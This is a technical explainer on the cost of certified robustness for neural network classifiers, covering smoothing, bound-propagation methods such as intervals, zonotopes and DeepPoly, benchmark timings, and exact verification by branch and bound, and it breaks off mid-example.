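# The Cost of Certified Robustness and Whether It Can Run in Production

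## What a robustness certificate promises and how its cost is counted

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that looks for proofs that small changes to an input cannot change a model's prediction. It developed in response to adversarial examples, which researchers first reported in neural networks in 2013. These are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a normally accurate classifier gets them wrong. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a panda photograph that an image classifier labels a gibbon once an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise. Audio can be altered too, so that people hear a question about the time but a speech recogniser outputs an instruction to cancel a meeting.

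Finding such a perturbation is not hard. Training a network means calculating how its error changes with its weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker who has the network can keep the weights fixed and do much the same calculation for the input, changing it to increase the error.

A proof against this needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. That statement is the perturbation set: all the altered versions of an input that the defender assumes an attacker can produce. Most work takes it to be a ball of radius $r$ around the input $x$,

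$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le r\},$$

and most of the variety comes from how one measures distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one (square the change to each pixel value, add up, take the root). The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 limits the combined change across all pixels. An attacker could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 instead limits each pixel separately, so an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 levels at once.

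A certificate for an ℓ2 ball guarantees little about an ℓ∞ ball, and vice versa. Shifting every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by a single level is invisible, but it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, outside a ball of radius 1.0. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies an intrusion detector at ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, but an ℓ∞ attacker allowed to change each feature by 0.05 can move the input an ℓ2 distance of 0.19 to 0.26, beyond both radii.

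### What the certificate states

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write a certificate as a yes-or-no function of the input. If $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for $x$, then

$$\text{cert}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \text{ for every } x' \in B_r(x).$$

The certified radius of an input is the largest $r$ for which a given method can prove this.

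A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the predicted class's smallest lead over each rival, anywhere in the ball, is above zero, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), treats all certification as the problem of minimising this lead. A method can solve the problem exactly or settle for a number that the smallest lead cannot fall below.

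A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the perturbation set. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input whose prediction cannot change. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so an uncertified input may be vulnerable, or the bound may have been too loose. For example, if the true smallest lead is +0.1 but the method can only show that it is no lower than −0.2, the method cannot certify the input even though the prediction is stable.

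Incomplete certifiers are used because the exact problem is NP-complete, and every known complete method takes time that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Even a complete certifier would refuse some inputs, though. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that any non-degenerate classifier has boundaries between its classes, and that there will always be points arbitrarily close to them.

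A probabilistic method is sound only up to a failure probability that the user picks in advance, commonly 0.1%. A method that is sound in theory can also be unsound as implemented. Li and colleagues cite two groups who fooled complete verifiers by exploiting floating-point rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found exploitable unsoundness in existing certifiers for Lipschitz-bounded networks, some of which relied on an approximation (power iteration) that does not guarantee a true upper bound. They wrote a replacement and verified its code with a proof assistant. So "proved" in a published table usually means that only the mathematics has a proof, not the program that produced the numbers.

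### Proofs and attack tests

The evidence for defences without certificates comes from testing them against attacks. The best known, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and adds them to the training data. Researchers then attack the finished model and count how many predictions survive, which measures its robustness only to the attacks they tried. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount that adversarial training countered the early single-step attacks, multi-step attacks got round it, defensive distillation countered those, and later attacks broke distillation.

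The share of predictions that survive an attack is an upper limit on the share that are robust, and the share that can be certified is a lower limit. Leino and colleagues report both for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Their conventionally trained network classified 85.7% of clean images correctly. A standard attack cut that to 31.9%, and their certifier proved none of the predictions robust, so the true figure lies anywhere from 0 to 31.9%. For the network they trained for certification, accuracy under attack was 69.2%, and the certifier proved 58.4%. A stronger attack could lower the 69.2% figure, but not below 58.4% if the certifier is sound.

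That 58.4% is a certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. For a test set $S$ with true labels $y_x$ and certified radii $R(x)$,

$$CA(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) = y_x \text{ and } R(x) \ge r\right].$$

Wrong answers and refusals both lower certified accuracy, which some authors call verified robust accuracy. The certified ratio counts every certified input, whether or not the predicted label is correct.

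The gap between certified ratio and certified accuracy can be large enough to mislead. Using randomised smoothing on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a certified ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08% at radius 0.14. About one in five certified predictions was therefore wrong. A certificate covers only a prediction's stability, and a wrong prediction can be as stable as a right one. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input and so has a certified ratio of 100%.

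### Four families of method

Bound propagation, also called abstract interpretation, runs the network on a description of the whole perturbation set and computes bounds on every possible output. Exact search splits the problem into smaller ones until it can settle each of them. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, returns the class that wins the vote, and derives a radius from the margin. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known cap on how fast its outputs can change, so the lead of the top class converts directly into a safe distance. *Robust Privacy* (2026) sorts existing methods by the kind of guarantee they give. Smoothing differs from the others because its certificates can fail with at most a chosen probability, whereas those from bound propagation and exact search are deterministic.

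### The five costs

The basic unit of cost is the forward pass, one ordinary run of the model on one input. An uncertified prediction takes one. In the ImageNet experiment just described, smoothing took 2,000 per image: 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. It matters which of these a paper counts. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute with a weaker guarantee, one that holds only on average over future inputs. It certifies in a single pass, a saving of 1,950 times on that step. But the label still takes its 50, so the operator pays for 51 passes and saves a factor of 39. (Their paper gives both figures, which not every paper would.)

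For methods that don't sample, the amount of computation has to be converted into forward passes. Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer for the simplest form of bound propagation, which is in the same range as a forward pass. Exact search has no fixed count because the work depends on how much splitting each input needs.

Latency is the time between the arrival of an input and the answer. For smoothing, it is a separate measure from compute, though people often quote the two as if they were the same. The noisy copies are independent, so an operator can run them in parallel; Cullen and colleagues call the process "embarrassingly parallel". Suppose one pass takes 5 milliseconds. Two thousand passes in a row take 10 seconds, while a hundred processors sharing them equally finish in a tenth of a second. The processors still do 2,000 passes' worth of work, and they are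 unavailable for other queries while they do it. A service that handles 1,000 queries a second would need capacity for two million passes a second, however it scheduled them. Batching can make use of some idle hardware time, but that is a one-off gain and doesn't reduce the number of passes. Bound propagation gains less from extra processors on any single input, because it has to finish one layer before it can start the next.

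Memory is a separate constraint from running time, and a method can use little of one and a lot of the other. When Leino and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 test set, smoothing used about 20 megabytes per image and took more than ten hours. An older method based on relaxing the network's equations took 42 minutes but used over 1,400 megabytes per image. Their Lipschitz-bounded network needed 1.8 megabytes and certified all 10,000 images in under half a second.

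Part of that speed comes from how the network was trained. Certified training optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, which makes the finished network easier to certify but usually takes more computation than ordinary training. Here it took 6.9 seconds per pass through the training data, against 1.8 for conventional training, and needed 800 passes instead of 115, so training took roughly 27 times as long. Each model is trained only once, so a service with enough traffic will soon save more time than the extra training took.

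The last cost is accuracy. Techniques that make a network certifiable tend to make it less accurate on clean inputs, and only some of its correct answers can then be certified. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct on 67% of images when tuned for radius 0.5, and both correct and certified on 49%. When tuned for radius 3.0, it was correct on 44% and both correct and certified on 12%. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inevitable. Mangal and colleagues argue that it is avoidable in principle if inputs with different true labels lie far enough apart, because a function then exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify computationally. They concede that training may not find it.

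### Certifying a test set and certifying a query

How much each of these costs matters depends on when certification happens. A developer can certify a fixed test set before release, or the running system can certify each input as it arrives.

Pre-release certification estimates certified accuracy, which Mangal and colleagues prove is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays inside the ball. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least $2r$ apart, and that attackers start from inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. The estimate also has sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, a test set of 10,000 images could overstate the true figure by about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 500 images, the margin is about 5.5 points. Smoothing papers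 typically certify only 500 images, 1% of the ImageNet validation set, to save time.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) note in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that the assumption about distributions is hard to guarantee in practice, especially when adversaries are present, because most attacks on machine learning work by shifting the data. Even if the assumption held, the result would still be an average. A certified accuracy of 58.4% does not show whether a particular new image is among the 58.4%. To address this gap, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes running the robustness check on each input at the moment of use.

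Per-query certification returns the model's prediction $f(x)$ if $\text{cert}(x) = 1$, meaning that the prediction is constant within distance $r$ of $x$, and otherwise abstains. The system receives only the input the attacker sent, not the clean original. But distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the input by at most $r$, the original lies within $r$ of the received input and would have gotten the same prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues observe that some perturbation sets lack this symmetry. If an attacker can insert words into a text, the certifier has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

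A user can trust a certified prediction only in the sense that no perturbation within the stated set has changed it. The label may still be wrong, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who moved the input further than $r$.

Lorenz and colleagues point out that abstention also requires a fallback, perhaps a slower system or a person, to handle every uncertified query, and that a spam filter can tolerate this more easily than a car's obstacle detector can.

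Certifying 10,000 test images with smoothing, at 2,000 passes each, takes 20 million passes, but they are run only once and can be left overnight. A service with a million queries a day would need two billion passes every day, and the 2,000 for each query would have to finish while someone waits. Mangal and colleagues conclude that smoothing, constraint solving and linear relaxation all take too much computation to use on live queries. They, including three researchers who had devised a Lipschitz check, consider such checks suitable because the developer can compute the network's constant in advance.

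## Abstract interpretation and the cost of propagating bounds

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to prove facts about every run of a program without trying every input. For a neural network, the certifier passes a description of the perturbation set through the layers one at a time. The rule for each layer must be sound, meaning that the resulting description must cover every value the layer could produce. It usually covers some impossible values too, because only fairly simple sets are practical to compute with.

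The predicted class's lead over a rival is the difference between their scores, so the certifier can bound it like any other weighted sum. If the lower bound is negative, a tighter method or an exact search may still determine whether the rival can overtake the predicted class.

Most of this work deals with networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Affine layers, which include both fully connected and convolutional ones, compute weighted sums of their inputs plus constants. ReLU layers compute max(0, z) for each value z. A network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over [0, 1], which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, 0.5), and let

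$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(h_1) - \text{ReLU}(h_2) + 0.5.$$

Take $y$ to be the lead of the predicted class. The certifier has to show that it stays positive over the whole square.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron (each value that a layer computes). To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

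Here $h_1$ lies in [0, 2] and $h_2$ in [0, 1.5]. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lower bound on $y$ is 0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −1 and the upper bound is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Since $y$ could be negative or positive within these bounds, they don't establish its sign.

No input reaches the lower end, because it combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires both inputs to be 0, with $h_2 = 1.5$, which requires both to be 1. The bound includes it anyway because two separate ranges don't record that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before.

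### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps that record by writing every neuron in terms of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Put $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2$. Then

$$h_1 = 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.75 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first and adding 0.5 gives $y = 0.75 + 0.25e_2$. The $e_1$ terms cancel, so $y$ lies in [0.5, 1] and the certificate holds.

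Affine layers lose nothing under this scheme, and neither do ReLUs whose inputs have a fixed sign. An unstable ReLU, whose input z can be positive or negative within the perturbation set, has a bend in it that no single linear expression can follow. DeepZ, a zonotope certifier from 2018, encloses the bend between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, which are 0 at z = l and u at z = u:

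$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. DeepZ then adds a new symbol for the position between the two lines.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For a range of [−1, 1] the gap is 0.5, and for [−0.1, 1] it is 0.09. So loose ranges in early layers make more ReLUs unstable and also loosen the lines around each unstable one.

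### Linear bounds and back-substitution

DeepPoly, published in 2019, stores numeric lower and upper bounds for each neuron, along with lower and upper bounds that are linear expressions in other neurons, according to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025). For an affine neuron, both expressions are the neuron's own formula. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) lays out three cases for a ReLU. If the input is never negative, the output equals the input. If the input is never positive, the output is zero. Otherwise, the certifier bounds the output with a lower and an upper line, which DeepPoly allows to have different slopes.

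The upper line is the same as DeepZ's. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls these lines equally tight, in the sense that none lies above another over the whole range. A common rule minimises the area between the upper and lower lines by choosing slope 1 when u > −l and slope 0 when u < −l.

To bound a neuron, DeepPoly starts with its formula in terms of the layer before and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's own linear bound. For an upper bound on the result, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper expression and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower one. DeepPoly adds up the terms, then repeats the step for the layer before that, until only the network's inputs are left. This is back-substitution. The last step is to find the largest value of a linear expression over the perturbation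 set, for which *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the closed form

$$\max_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le r} (a \cdot x + b) = a \cdot x_0 + b + r\,\|a\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

$\|a\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball, and their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball. Intervals cannot describe an ℓ2 ball, so they have to start from the box around it. With $d$ inputs, the corners of that box are $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is about 55 times for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

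In the example, back-substitution begins with $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1) - \text{ReLU}(h_2) + 0.5$. Stopping there and inserting the ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$ would give [−1, 2.5] again. Both ReLUs are stable, so one more step gives $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 + 0.5x_2) + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5x_2$, which lies in [0.5, 1].

So far zonotopes and linear bounds do equally well, but they differ if we subtract 0.5 from $h_2$, so that it ranges over [−0.5, 1] and its ReLU is unstable. The lower bound on $y$ uses the upper line, $\tfrac{2}{3}(h_2 + 0.5)$, and equals 0.5. The upper bound on $y$ uses the lower line and equals 2.5 − $s$, where $s$ is that line's slope. DeepZ has to use the upper line's slope of 2/3, while DeepPoly can use a slope of 1, which gives the true maximum of 1.5.

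| Method | $y$ in the original example | $y$ with 0.5 subtracted from $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.83] |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| True range | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |

Slope 1 was the right choice here, but no rule always picks the best slope. *Fastened CROWN* reports that tighter lines around individual neurons can produce looser bounds on the output. Still, *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) ranks DeepPoly above zonotopes for precision on neural networks.

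Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) independently developed much the same method, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN also bounds each activation between two lines and works back to the input. It handles smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, required the two lines to be parallel, and dropping that requirement raised the certified radius by up to 26%. On a network of over 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute per input on one processor core. On ReLU networks, the full version of CROWN is as precise as DeepPoly.

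### Counting the multiplications

In a network of $L$ fully connected layers with $n$ neurons each, a forward pass multiplies an $n \times n$ matrix by a vector at every layer, for a total of about $Ln^2$ multiplications.

Intervals take about twice that. If $c$ holds the midpoints of the ranges and $\rho$ their half-widths, an affine layer with weights $W$ has new midpoints $Wc + b$ and new half-widths $|W|\rho$, so there are two matrix-vector products. (The four products per layer mentioned earlier come from handling positive and negative weights separately for each end of the range.)

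Back-substitution costs far more because it carries a whole matrix of coefficients, with one row for each neuron it is bounding. Passing $n$ rows back through one layer multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices, at a cost of $n^3$. The neurons in layer $\ell$ have to go back through $\ell - 1$ earlier layers, so the total is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\ell - 1)\,n^3 \approx \frac{L^2 n^3}{2}.$$

Dividing by $Ln^2$, the number of multiplications in a forward pass, shows that back-substitution takes as much work as $Ln/2$ forward passes. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, a forward pass takes 10 million multiplications, intervals take 20 million and back-substitution takes 50 billion, or 5,000 forward passes. The back-substitution figure counts one bound per neuron, and the work can double because the lower and upper expressions usually differ once there are unstable ReLUs.

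Zonotopes require a similar amount of computation. Each neuron has a coefficient for every symbol, with one symbol per input and one for each unstable ReLU processed so far. With 1,000 inputs, the example network would need roughly as many multiplications as 1,000 forward passes if all its ReLUs were stable, and 5,000 if none were.

Most of the computation in back-substitution is for the hidden layers. Their ranges are needed only to set the lines around each ReLU, and they can be found with less work. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitutes only from the outputs. With ten classes, it back-substitutes about ten rows instead of thousands, for a total of around 12 forward passes in the example. Another option is to stop each back-substitution after a fixed number of steps, so that computation grows in proportion to depth rather than its square. *Scalable and Modular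 Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tried this on eight networks with up to 88,544 hidden neurons and found that each extra step back improved the bounds by less than the one before.

### Convolutions, GPUs and memory

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on a small window of the layer before, so back-substitution can skip every coefficient outside that window. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a DeepPoly implementation built around this idea. Each step back through a layer with filter width $f$ and stride $s$ (the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs) changes the window's width from $w$ to $(w - 1)s + f$. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, the width grows from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and so on.

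Keeping only the coefficients inside each neuron's window saves a lot of memory at first. Suppose each layer is 32 × 32 with 64 channels, or 65,536 neurons. A full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than the 16-gigabyte GPU that Müller and colleagues used could hold. Keeping only the 3 × 3 windows takes about 150 megabytes. Five layers back, the windows are 11 × 11 and the matrix takes 2 gigabytes. After 16 layers, the window is wider than the image, so no coefficients can be left out.

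A convolution's forward pass reuses the same few weights at every position, but back-substitution loses this saving as soon as it passes a ReLU layer. Each ReLU has its own slope, which depends on the range of its input, so the coefficients at different positions are no longer equal and have to be stored separately. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in storage at 1,024 times for a 32 × 32 layer.

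This is why these computations often run out of memory before they run out of time, and a computation stops if its matrices do not fit on the GPU. The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, have 3.2 million neurons each, and a full matrix between them would take about 41 terabytes. Müller and colleagues found that implementations built on standard GPU libraries ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly avoids this by processing the rows in batches small enough to fit. The rows are independent, so the result is the same, but the GPU has to process the batches one at a time.

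GPUs otherwise suit the method, since back-substitution is mostly large matrix multiplication. On a convolutional network with 230,000 neurons, GPUPoly's median time per image was 4.54 milliseconds, compared with 309 seconds for the earlier DeepPoly program on a 14-core processor. Some of that 68,000-fold speedup comes from skipping back-substitution where it isn't needed. GPUPoly first computes interval bounds, and if these show that a neuron's ReLU is stable, tighter bounds would not change how it treats the ReLU. GPUPoly's time includes the work of accounting for rounding errors, which doubles its memory use and more than doubles the arithmetic.

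Müller and colleagues also counted how many images GPUPoly and CROWN-IBP could each prove robust. They ran both methods on every correctly classified image in the 10,000-image test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They tested all four networks below at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Correct | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, CROWN-IBP / GPUPoly |
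|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3,010 neurons | ordinary | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 0.13 ms / 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,000 | ordinary | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 0.30 ms / 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 230,000 | certified (DiffAI) | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 | 0.90 ms / 4.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 230,000 | certified (CROWN-IBP) | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 0.27 ms / 3.83 ms |

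On the ordinarily trained networks, the faster method certified none of the images, while full back-substitution certified most of them. On the network trained to optimise CROWN-IBP's bounds, full back-substitution certified only nine more images than the faster method and took 14 times as long. So the precision a certifier needs depends heavily on how the network was trained. The networks that were easy to certify on CIFAR-10 classified fewer than half the test images correctly.

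### Scepter

Singh and colleagues present Scepter, which speeds up bound propagation without changing the bounds. They note that existing tools spend much of their time on bookkeeping. Before each multiplication, the CPU works out which blocks of coefficients can be non-zero and how to lay out the result, and the GPU often sits idle until the CPU finishes. Because this bookkeeping depends only on the network's architecture, Scepter does it once, generates a program for that architecture, and reuses the program for any weights and any input. The proof that the bounds stay the same assumes exact arithmetic, so unlike GPUPoly's guarantee, it does not cover rounding errors in the compiled program.

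The evaluation of Scepter covered eight analyses on 44 networks, using one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The analyses included intervals, CROWN-IBP, DeepZ, DeepPoly and BoxPoly, which is DeepPoly with the shortcut for stable ReLUs. The evaluation compared Scepter with six other tools. On the networks that both tools could finish, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA (a widely used bound-propagation library), 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly, 22 times as fast as IVAN and 31 times as fast as Neuton, the system on which Scepter is built. LUNA was compared only on other analyses. ERAN runs only on CPUs, and Scepter was 87 times as fast when it also ran on a CPU.

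These averages are weighted towards small networks, which make up 28 of the 44. The gain over auto_LiRPA on DeepPoly falls from 8.5 times on networks with under 10,000 neurons to just under 2 times on those with 100,000 to a million. This may be because the bookkeeping is a smaller share of the work when the matrices are large.

Scepter can also handle larger networks. It used 1.4 times less memory than auto_LiRPA for DeepPoly, partly by bounding neurons in groups and discarding each group's coefficients before starting the next. It completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. None of the other DeepPoly tools finished either network, and the largest they completed was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. GPUPoly did finish ResNet50 when it could use the shortcut, taking 664 seconds per image compared with Scepter's 99. The verifier α,β-CROWN,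 which adds exact search to bound propagation, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

The appendix gives absolute times per image, from which the following are Scepter's own:

| Network | Neurons | ℓ∞ radius | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | BoxPoly | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.044 ms | 0.070 ms | 0.60 ms | 0.66 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 0.2 | 0.46 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.9 ms | 11.9 ms |
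| ResNet18, certified training | 558,080 | 0.001 | 79 ms | 86 ms | 146 ms | 8.0 s |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 558,080 | 0.00004 | 81 ms | 89 ms | 5.0 s | 8.4 s |
| ResNet34, certified training | 967,680 | 0.001 | 117 ms | 132 ms | 297 ms | 45 s |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 2,940,928 | 0.00004 | 129 ms | 156 ms | 99 s | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 0.000075 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 509 s | 909 s |

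The appendix has no times for ordinary inference, so the nearest substitute is the time for interval propagation. DeepPoly took 1,470 times as long as interval propagation on ResNet50 and 380 times as long on VGG-16. If interval propagation takes as long as two forward passes, DeepPoly would take as long as about 2,900 forward passes on ResNet50 and 760 on VGG-16.

Those are probably underestimates, because the interval runs look slow for the amount of arithmetic they involve. A forward pass of VGG-16 takes about 31 billion floating-point operations, and an A100 can do up to 19.5 trillion a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, a pass would take 16 milliseconds, and DeepPoly's 909 seconds would be enough for about 57,000 passes. Randomised smoothing, at the 2,000 passes per image described earlier, would take much less time.

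At these speeds, certifying a 10,000-image test set with DeepPoly on one A100 would take 22 days for ResNet50 and 105 days for VGG-16. CROWN-IBP would take 26 minutes for ResNet50, but its bounds may well be too loose to certify any of the images.

On the small fully connected network, DeepPoly takes only 15 times as long as interval propagation, although it needs several hundred times as many multiplications. This is probably because interval propagation leaves most of the GPU unused on a network this small, so extra multiplications add little time until the GPU is fully used.

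The two ResNet18 rows show how much the shortcut depends on training. The networks have the same architecture, and DeepPoly takes about eight seconds on each. BoxPoly takes 146 milliseconds on the network with certified training and 5 seconds on the other, even though the radius for the second is 25 times smaller. Müller and colleagues' best-known result, about 34.5 milliseconds for a 34-layer network with a million neurons, also relies on the shortcut. When Singh and colleagues ran GPUPoly on a ResNet34 of that size, it took 0.41 seconds with the shortcut and 492 seconds without it.

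### What the completed runs proved

A run counted as complete if the tool returned bounds within the time limit, so bounds like the [−1, 2.5] in the worked example would count. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" of the largest networks, but their tables for these networks give times and speedups, not the number of images proved robust.

The radii are also tiny. ResNet50's is 0.00004 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is about a hundredth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. VGG-16's is about a fiftieth of a level, and ResNet34's a quarter. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one level, so each of these balls contains no 8-bit image except the original. A certificate at such a radius could still cover small numerical differences that arise after the image is loaded, but not an attacker's edits to the file. The usual benchmark radius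 of 8/255 is 784 times ResNet50's. Larger balls make more ReLUs unstable and loosen every bound, so success at 0.00004 is little evidence that the same analysis would prove anything at 8/255.

Singh and colleagues do count proofs in a separate study of input splitting, which divides the input region into smaller regions and bounds each one. One set of problems contained 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, with a limit of 25 seconds for each. Using Scepter to compute the bounds, the procedure proved all 80, each within 19 seconds. With auto_LiRPA and the same search settings, it solved 12 and timed out on the other 68. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million regions a second, about 5.4 times auto_LiRPA's rate.

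The jump from 12 to 80 exaggerates the difference. Scepter was 5.4 times as fast, so 19 seconds of its time corresponds to about 103 seconds of auto_LiRPA's, and both would probably have finished everything with a limit of two minutes instead of 25 seconds. The results on the other set, 36 safety problems from nine control systems with a limit of 100 seconds each, are consistent with this. Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA 32, and 18 of each tool's answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. On the problems both solved, Scepter was 3.4 times as fast.

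## Exact verification by splitting the problem

Bound propagation leaves some inputs undecided. For these inputs, the lower bound on the lead is negative, but an attack finds no perturbation that changes the prediction. An exact verifier runs on such an input until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) credits to Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on the Reluplex solver. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one forward pass. But no known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

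Verification is this hard because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns a formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses into a network with one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ ReLUs. One way to build a network of that size is to let each input $x_i$ range over [0, 1], with 1 for true and 0 for false, and to write $s_j$ for the sum of the three terms in clause $j$, where "not $x$" counts as $1 - x$. Then let

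$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \text{ReLU}(1 - s_j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \left[\text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\right].$$

Each term of $y_2$ is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so $y_2 \le 0$ only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. In that case, each unsatisfied clause lowers $y_1$ by 1, so $y_1 \ge 1$ only if every clause holds. An input that meets both conditions is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly find or rule out such inputs in every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

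Trained networks may be much easier to verify than the worst case, because they aren't built from logic puzzles. If the signs of all the ReLU inputs are fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and its lowest lead over an ℓ∞ ball is easy to compute. But with $k$ unstable ReLUs, the worst case is $2^k$ sign patterns. At 10,000 patterns a second, checking them all would take 30 hours for $k = 30$ (1.07 billion patterns) and three and a half years for $k = 40$.

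### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can settle many patterns at once. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the lead. If it is positive, this problem needs no more work.
2. If it is negative, run the network on the input that the bound suggests as a counterexample. If the prediction really does change there, stop, because the input is not robust.
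3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two. One subproblem assumes that the ReLU's input is at least zero and the other that it is negative, so the ReLU is linear in both.
4. Repeat for each subproblem. Once none are left, the prediction is certified.

For example, take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the lead be

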